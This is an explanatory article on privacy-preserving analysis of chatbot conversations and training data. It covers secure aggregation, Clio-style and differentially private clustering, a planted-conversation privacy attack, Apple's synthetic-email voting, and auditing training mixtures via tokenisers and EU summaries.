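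### Adding up encrypted answers

In May 2026, Google announced a method that protects data with cryptography as well as trusted hardware. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers keep finding new side channels in trusted execution environments, so the data needs to stay safe even if the hardware fails. Their method uses secure aggregation, which lets a server learn a sum without seeing the individual values.

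In a simplified example, three phones have the values 1, 0 and 1 to report. Each adds a secret random number, say 17, 42 and 8, and sends the result. The server receives 18, 42 and 9, which add up to 69. A separate group of helpers reveals only the sum of the secret numbers, 67, which the server subtracts to get the true total of 2. In Google's system, the helpers are a small committee of other users' devices, and they unlock the total with noise already added. All of this runs in a trusted execution environment, so outsiders can check that the server is following the protocol.

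Earlier versions needed each phone to stay online for several rounds of messages. If ten phones become available each second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and by then some of the first phones may have disconnected. The new protocol needs only one message from each phone that contributes data.

Gascón and Raykova don't name their protocol, but it resembles one they had already published in *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024). In both, each device sends one message and the protocol relies on a committee, which had 100 members in *Willow*'s experiments. *Willow*'s privacy guarantee holds if most committee members are honest and do not collude with the server. For a list of 100,000 numbers, each device uploads less than 500 kilobytes and the server needs about 0.4 seconds of computation per device. With 100,000 devices, that is around 11 hours of computation, which several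 machines could share.

This gives roughly the accuracy of central noise. It also limits the harm from dishonest users. If the system rejects oversized values, a false "health" answer adds one person to the total, compared with more than three under local noise at ε = 1. The drawback is that the phone must do the classification, because the server can only add records together and never decrypts an individual one for a language model to read.

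Google plans to use the method for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps apps detect unwanted content by processing it on the phone. Its developers want to know how often the detectors are right without seeing the content that triggered them.

### Conversations the provider already holds

But when a chatbot runs on a company's servers, the provider normally has the conversations already. The remaining questions are who inside the company reads them and what the published results reveal.

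Anthropic's tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, discards small groups, and has another model write a title and description for each remaining group. A final model checks the descriptions for private information. Staff who use the tool see only these descriptions and the size of each group. According to *Clio* (2024), the tool reconstructed the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy. None of the steps adds noise, so the method has no differential privacy parameter ε.

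Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations themselves. At that size, the sampling error on a 2% share is about 0.03 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the model's judgements. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying text. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude traffic.

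Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an example of how this happens. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where nothing went wrong. The published groups would then make problems look much more common than they are. Anthropic advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable".

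*Urania*, from Google, adds a formal privacy guarantee to the same idea. It groups the conversations with a differentially private algorithm and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model describes each group using only its most common keywords, so it has no private text to repeat.

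The guarantee can remove a lot of detail. In tests on public chatbot conversations, the descriptions without noise covered 91% of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio. Coverage fell to 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest. Even the strictest setting was fairly loose, with the ε for each step adding up to about 5 per conversation, compared with 17 for the weakest. A language model comparing the descriptions chose the private ones 62–70% of the time, but when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

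*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) also tests whether an attacker could tell if a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected copy of Clio, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was too weak even against the unprotected copy for the comparison to show much, so the case for Urania depends on its proof of differential privacy.

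Strong privacy is easier to achieve with more data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images and still found over 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04. Random sampling helps keep ε this low. If each conversation has a 2% chance of being sampled, and the selection stays secret, an analysis at ε = 1 gives each conversation a guarantee of about ε = 0.034.

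The study found, for example, that nearly 80% of conversations in the social and viral groups involved pictures of people. Finer comparisons are less reliable. In a ranking of countries by how often users specified the exact position of objects, Estonia came third with 29.1% and the United States tenth with 28.1%. The ranking included any country with more than 100 such conversations. A country that barely qualified would have a sampling error of over two percentage points, even before any noise was added.

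### Groups that change and categories that don't

Urania and Clio are good for finding uses that nobody thought to ask about, but they are awkward for measuring trends. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that their groups depend on the data. A new month of conversations produces new groups that may not match the old ones, and conversations about one subject may be spread over several groups. If "tax advice" appears in March but not in April, the algorithm may simply have divided the conversations differently.

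Razeghi's alternative, DP-SPIN, uses a list of concepts fixed in advance, like the five categories in the running example. Each conversation contributes a total weight of at most one, which can be split between several concepts. The system then adds up each user's weights and scales the result down if it exceeds a limit. If the limit is one, a user with 50 conversations has no more influence than a user with one conversation, and the guarantee covers everything the user sent. Urania's guarantee covers only one conversation.

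*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions an analyst wants to answer. A language model identifies the attributes those questions require, such as the user's task and requested format. The system then builds a tree of categories for each attribute, using noisy counts to find common categories in the data and a language model to suggest ones that the noise may have hidden. Finally, it releases an artificial table in which each row has a category for every attribute. The table roughly preserves how often categories occur together, though its rows do not describe real conversations.

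In the comparison, a language model answered factual questions about WildChat using only what each method had released. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIP | 63.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Single-level categories found in the data | 45.3% | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| Single-level categories chosen beforehand | 35.0% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
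| Urania | 6.0% | 7.3% | 7.0% |

The second row is based on Google's sealed-server approach. A larger ε hardly helps any of the methods, probably because the privacy noise is already small with 838,000 conversations. Having released categories that are detailed enough for the question matters more. SHIP's score drops by nearly ten points between ε = 1 and ε = 5, so differences of that size may have little to do with privacy.

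The comparison also favours SHIP because Chen and colleagues designed it to answer questions known in advance, while Urania is for open-ended exploration. The reference answers come from a three-level set of categories like SHIP's own. SHIP did badly on a question about the order in which conversations moved between topics, because long sequences were too rare to distinguish from the noise. Its privacy guarantee, like Urania's, covers one record.

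### The dispute over Clio

Clio's protections depend on language models leaving out private details and on the system discarding small groups. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could defeat these protections. They ran their own copy of Clio on a mix of artificial medical conversations and real ones from WildChat. An attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was nearly always right. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. The model that checks for private information failed to detect major leaks.

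Anthropic commissioned an outside audit of the data from its 2026 pilot. Researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit. They could not identify any user or find any violation of Anthropic's stated privacy rules. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

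Both results can be right. The auditors looked for leaks in descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish, and there is no sign that anyone had tampered with the underlying data. Annamalai and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker plants conversations in that data. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know when a study was running or what question it covered, and the planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may have information about the studies, and that malicious users already send very large numbers of conversations.

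The audit is good evidence that the published descriptions do not expose people by accident. It provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could learn, and Anthropic's argument that such attacks are impractical weakens as more outsiders help to design studies. Ted, in *Research highlight*, reports that the same attack was much less successful against Urania, even at ε = 25. Ted also thinks that Anthropic should have explained what Clio's protection relied on, but that Clio may not need differential privacy while its results stay inside a company with good security. That seems reasonable, but once a provider publishes the results or shares them widely, a formal guarantee is worth some loss of detail.

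### Which method suits whom

Local noise is the best choice for people who do not want to trust a server, a chip maker or a committee, if the collector only needs the shares of common categories. For most other purposes, using an intermediary between users and a central collector works better.

Suppose 100 hospitals each run an AI model for 1,000 staff, already hold the usage records, and want to tell the model's developer how people use it. If every hospital randomised each person's category at ε = 1, the combined count of health users would be off by about 440. Adding central noise to each hospital's total instead would reduce the error to about 14, and the developer would still see no individual records.

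A provider could also remove embarrassing conversations before the analysis begins. Attestation can't detect this, because it shows which program ran, not whether the program received all the logs. An auditor could test for missing logs by sending a thousand requests on a rare topic from ordinary accounts and checking that the count for that topic rises by about a thousand. This works only if the analysis covers all traffic and the provider can't recognise the test accounts.

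| Who wants the figures | Suitable method | Who can read the requests | What others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot developer | Central noise on fixed categories, with Clio-style groups for internal exploration | The developer | The developer's handling of its logs |
| Device maker | Secure aggregation for simple counts, sealed servers for free text, local noise where users trust no server | Nobody but the user, unless the protection fails | The device software, plus the committee or chip maker where the method uses one |
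| Customer reporting its own use | Central noise on the customer's totals | The customer | The customer's counting |
| Outside auditor | Central noise applied by attested code, checked with test requests | The provider | That the provider supplied complete logs |

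## Estimating the make-up of training data

The methods described so far also apply to the text that models learn from. A developer may want training or test examples that resemble the emails on people's phones, without collecting any emails. An auditor may want to know what data a company used to train a finished model. Privatised reports suit the developer's problem well because each device can check its own emails. The auditor's problem is harder because the company under audit usually holds most of the evidence.

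### Apple's synthetic emails

Polls like those for Genmoji work for short prompt fragments, but emails are too long and varied for questions about exact wording. Apple instead asks devices which of many invented emails is most like the real ones:

1. A language model writes a large set of synthetic emails on many topics, without seeing anyone's real emails. One example is an invitation to play tennis.
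2. Apple converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length. Similar texts get similar numbers.
3. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose users have opted in to sharing analytics.
4. Each device computes embeddings for a few recent emails and picks the synthetic email closest to them.
5. Apple collects the choices under differential privacy and finds the most popular candidates.
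6. It can then generate variants of the popular candidates, for instance by replacing "tennis" with "soccer", and send them out for another round.

The winning emails can be used to train a model or to test features such as email summaries. In April 2025, Apple was using the method in beta software and planned to extend it. In its current privacy statement, Apple (2026) says that if users opt in, it may collect aggregated trends about the content Apple Intelligence processes. As with Genmoji, Apple gives no ε for the email method. It also doesn't give the number of candidates.

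### Emails that match no candidate

Each device picks one item from a fixed list, so this is a categorical estimate with synthetic emails as the categories. Researchers call the general method of generating candidates, voting and varying the winners Private Evolution. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) gives the voting rule. If the candidates are c₁, …, c_m and d measures the distance between embeddings, a private text x votes for candidate

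$$\text{nn}(x)=\arg\min_i\, d(x,c_i).$$

A candidate's share is therefore the proportion of texts that are closer to it than to any other candidate, even if those texts are very different from it.

Suppose people receive four kinds of email, but the developer's list has candidates for only three because nobody thought of medical appointments. Appointment emails give a date, a time and a place, so the nearest candidate is the one about a work meeting.

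| Kind of email | True share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work meetings | 40% | 60% |
| Deliveries | 25% | 25% |
| Social plans | 15% | 15% |
| Medical appointments | 20% | Not on the list |

If 100,000 devices each vote for one email using plain randomised response at ε = 1, the estimated share of meeting emails has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points but is 20 points too high. Adding devices would reduce the standard error but not the 20-point error. A training set built from these estimates would have 50% more meeting emails than it should and no medical emails.

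If devices could answer "no match" when even the nearest candidate is too far away, the developer would learn that the list misses 20% of emails, though not what those emails are about.

Further rounds may not fill the gap. As Chien, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAPLE*, paraphrasing a pizza review many times is unlikely to produce a review of a Japanese restaurant. To make a better starting list, they collect noisy statistics on the attributes of the private texts, then ask a language model to write texts with those attributes, using donated texts as examples. They tested this on biology abstracts, with central noise protecting one abstract at a time. On a scale where 1 means that the synthetic and real texts have matching distributions, the method scored 0.68 at ε = 1, compared with 0.49 for donated examples alone.

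Even a topic that is on the list can disappear. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (McMillan, Talwar and Zhou, 2026) describes a case where 70% of texts are on one topic and 30% on another. The developer has two candidates for the larger topic and one for the smaller, and generates two variants of each. If the votes split evenly within each topic, the four variants on the larger topic get 17.5% each and the two on the smaller topic get 15% each. Keeping the top three eliminates the smaller topic, which may never return.

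The votes are still accurate in this case, since adding them up by topic gives 70% and 30%. Keeping only the candidates with the most votes causes the problem. Apple, where McMillan and Talwar work, also keeps the most frequently chosen candidates, according to its public description, though it may correct for the problem. The paper's solution considers the distances between candidates as well as their votes. In tests on medical abstracts and Reddit conversations, this was about as good as keeping the top-ranked candidates, and it covered more of the real text when ε was large.

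### Measured results

Apple's description includes no accuracy figures, but *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar method, using central noise and a guarantee that covers one text. GPT-3.5 wrote 2,000 synthetic peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The researchers trained a classifier on these and measured how often it correctly identified the subject area of a real review. Accuracy was 34.4% without selection, 45.4% with noiseless selection and 41.9% with selection at ε = 1. Selection under this strong privacy guarantee therefore kept about two-thirds of the gain from noiseless selection. A classifier trained on all the real reviews, without privacy, reached 65.1%.

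However, the researchers treated the subject areas as public and generated text for each one separately, so the test doesn't show whether the votes could have revealed how common each area was.

Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *PrE-Text*, came closer to Apple's setting by simulating 1,250 devices. Each device counted how many of its texts were nearest to each of up to 2,048 candidate texts, added a little noise and sent the counts through secure aggregation. The privacy guarantee covers all of a user's data. The researchers then trained a small language model on text based on the candidates selected by these counts. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in unseen private text.

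| Private text | Public data only | ε = 1.29 | ε = 7.58 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 70.2% | 71.8% | 72.1% | 73.0% |
| Forums | 66.1% | 67.2% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
| Microblogs | 66.9% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Coding questions | 63.3% | 65.0% | 65.6% | 68.0% |

At ε = 1.29, the synthetic text closed 36–57% of the gap between using only public data and using the private data without privacy protection. A much larger ε helped little, so privacy noise was probably not the main limit.

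This is not local differential privacy, because each device adds only 1/1,250 of the total noise variance and its message would reveal a lot if secure aggregation failed. Local differential privacy would add far too much noise for this task. If each of the 1,250 devices sent one vote at ε = 1.29 using unary encoding, the standard error for a typical candidate would be about 4 percentage points, compared with an average share of only 0.05%.

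Devices can also give more detailed feedback. In *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each device scores every candidate, and the server trains the language model to write more texts like the high-scoring ones. On biology abstracts, with ε = 1 for each user, this closed 68% of the accuracy gap between private and non-private training, compared with 52% for earlier selection methods and 10% for training directly on the devices.

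Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, do not use candidates. Each device works out which small region of the embedding space its text falls in. Two servers, which must not collude, find the regions with many texts and calculate a noisy average embedding for each. A model then turns the averages into text.

In a simulation with chatbot requests, at ε = 4 and one text per user, 96% of the paraphrased results were close to a common real text, and 82% of common real texts were close to a synthetic text. Private Evolution with a trusted curator scored 92% and 80%. But on Yelp reviews at the same ε, a classifier trained on the new method's output predicted about 32% of star ratings correctly, compared with 49% for one trained on Private Evolution's output.

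These coverage figures are weak evidence of each topic's share of the data. A synthetic set with one email per topic could cover every topic and still get all the proportions wrong. The new method also releases a count for each common region, which is better evidence of the data's make-up, though the method excludes rare texts by design.

A server could choose candidates to find out about a particular person. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) replaced 64 of 8,192 candidates with texts designed to attract a known user's votes. They tested whether the noisy totals revealed that the user was in the pool. The attack demonstrated an ε of at least 0.68 with natural text, and at least 1.11 when the user's texts and the planted candidates were random strings. Both are below the guaranteed limit of 1.695. With an unaltered list, the demonstrated ε was at most 0.27.

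### Who could report on a finished model

To audit a finished model, somebody who knows about its training data has to send the reports. The possible reporters know different things:

| Who reports | What the reports could reveal | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | The kinds of text they sold | What the developer discarded or got elsewhere |
| Annotators | The kinds of example they wrote or rated | Text the model learned from at other stages |
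| Rights holders | Which works they licensed | Whether the developer used other works without asking |
| The developer | The category of every document | Anything the developer hides |

Suppliers may want noise added to their reports because their contracts are confidential. But adding noise to each document's label wouldn't hide what a supplier sells. If all of its million documents were news, the noisy labels would still make that obvious. Protecting the supplier as a whole would mean collecting only one report from each, which is too few for an accurate estimate. With 50 suppliers answering a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, the standard error would be around 15 percentage points.

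A developer that holds the whole corpus can provide many more reports by randomising a label for each document. Suppose there are ten million documents in five categories, and 5% are books that the developer used without permission. At ε = 1, the standard error of the estimated share would be only 0.046 percentage points, and the auditor could not tell with any confidence which documents were the books.

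Adding noise protects the documents, but it doesn't let the auditor check whether the labels are true. If books made up about 5% of the training data and the developer relabelled half of them as web pages before adding the noise, the auditor would estimate the share of books at about 2.5%, with nearly the same standard error.

Reading some of the documents would be a better check. The developer could first give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the corpus and its labels, which would expose any later changes. The auditor would then choose documents at random and read them on the developer's premises. If 2.5% of the documents had false labels, reading 120 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The check still wouldn't prove that the developer trained the model on that corpus and nothing else.

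### Copies, documents and tokens

A corpus may contain many copies of the same text. If each copy's label gets fresh noise, an auditor who can link the copies could work out the true label, as with a person's repeated reports. Reusing one noisy label for all the copies avoids this but gives them all the same error. If every text in the ten-million-document corpus appeared ten times, there would then be only one million independent labels, and the standard error for the 5% category would rise from 0.046 to 0.14 percentage points.

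The auditor must also decide whether to count documents or tokens. Suppose 1% of documents are books with 100,000 tokens each, and the rest are web pages with 1,000 tokens each. Books then supply about 50% of the tokens. If the developer trains on the books twice and on the web pages once, books make up 67% of the tokens the model processes.

Weighting each noisy label by the document's length would give each category's share of tokens. However, the length could reveal the category that the noise is meant to hide, since a document with 100,000 tokens is probably a book. The developer could more safely pick tokens at random and report a noisy category for each token's source document, without giving the document's length. Long documents would be more likely to come up more than once, so the developer would need to reuse the same noisy label each time a document came up.

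### Evidence that needs no reports

An auditor can learn something about training data from a model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Most developers build one by byte-pair encoding, which starts with individual bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges it into a single token and repeats. The order of the merges therefore reflects how common different pairs were, and *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses it to estimate the mixture of languages, code and other sources in the sample.

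As an invented example, suppose "er" makes up 2% of adjacent pairs in English prose and 0.5% in code, while "()" makes up 0.1% in prose and 3% in code. If the tokeniser merged "()" before "er", then "()" must have been at least as common overall. With a share c of code and the rest prose, this means

$$0.1(1-c)+3c\;\ge\;2(1-c)+0.5c,$$

so at least 43% of the sample was code. Thousands of merges give thousands of such limits, which together can narrow down the mixture.

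The method was very precise on tokenisers with known training mixtures. It estimated that 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokeniser was not in English, and that about 60% of the data for the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenisers was code. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied.

The estimates describe the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. The same study found that Llama 3's tokeniser extends GPT-3.5's, so part of its merge list reflects another company's choices. The method needs access to the merge list and can't show whether a particular book was in the training data.

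The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) is a form describing a model's training data, which providers must complete before they put the model on the EU market. It begins with the provider, the model, and the types and overall size of the training data. According to the Spanish government's open-data site, datos.gob.es (2025), the requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027.

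The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template "a common minimal baseline". A summary can cover data that leaves no trace in the tokeniser, but it is the developer's own account. Comparing it with the tokeniser could expose some errors. For example, if a summary described mostly English text but a tokeniser built for the same model suggested that 40% of the text was in other languages, an auditor would have good reason to ask for the underlying records.
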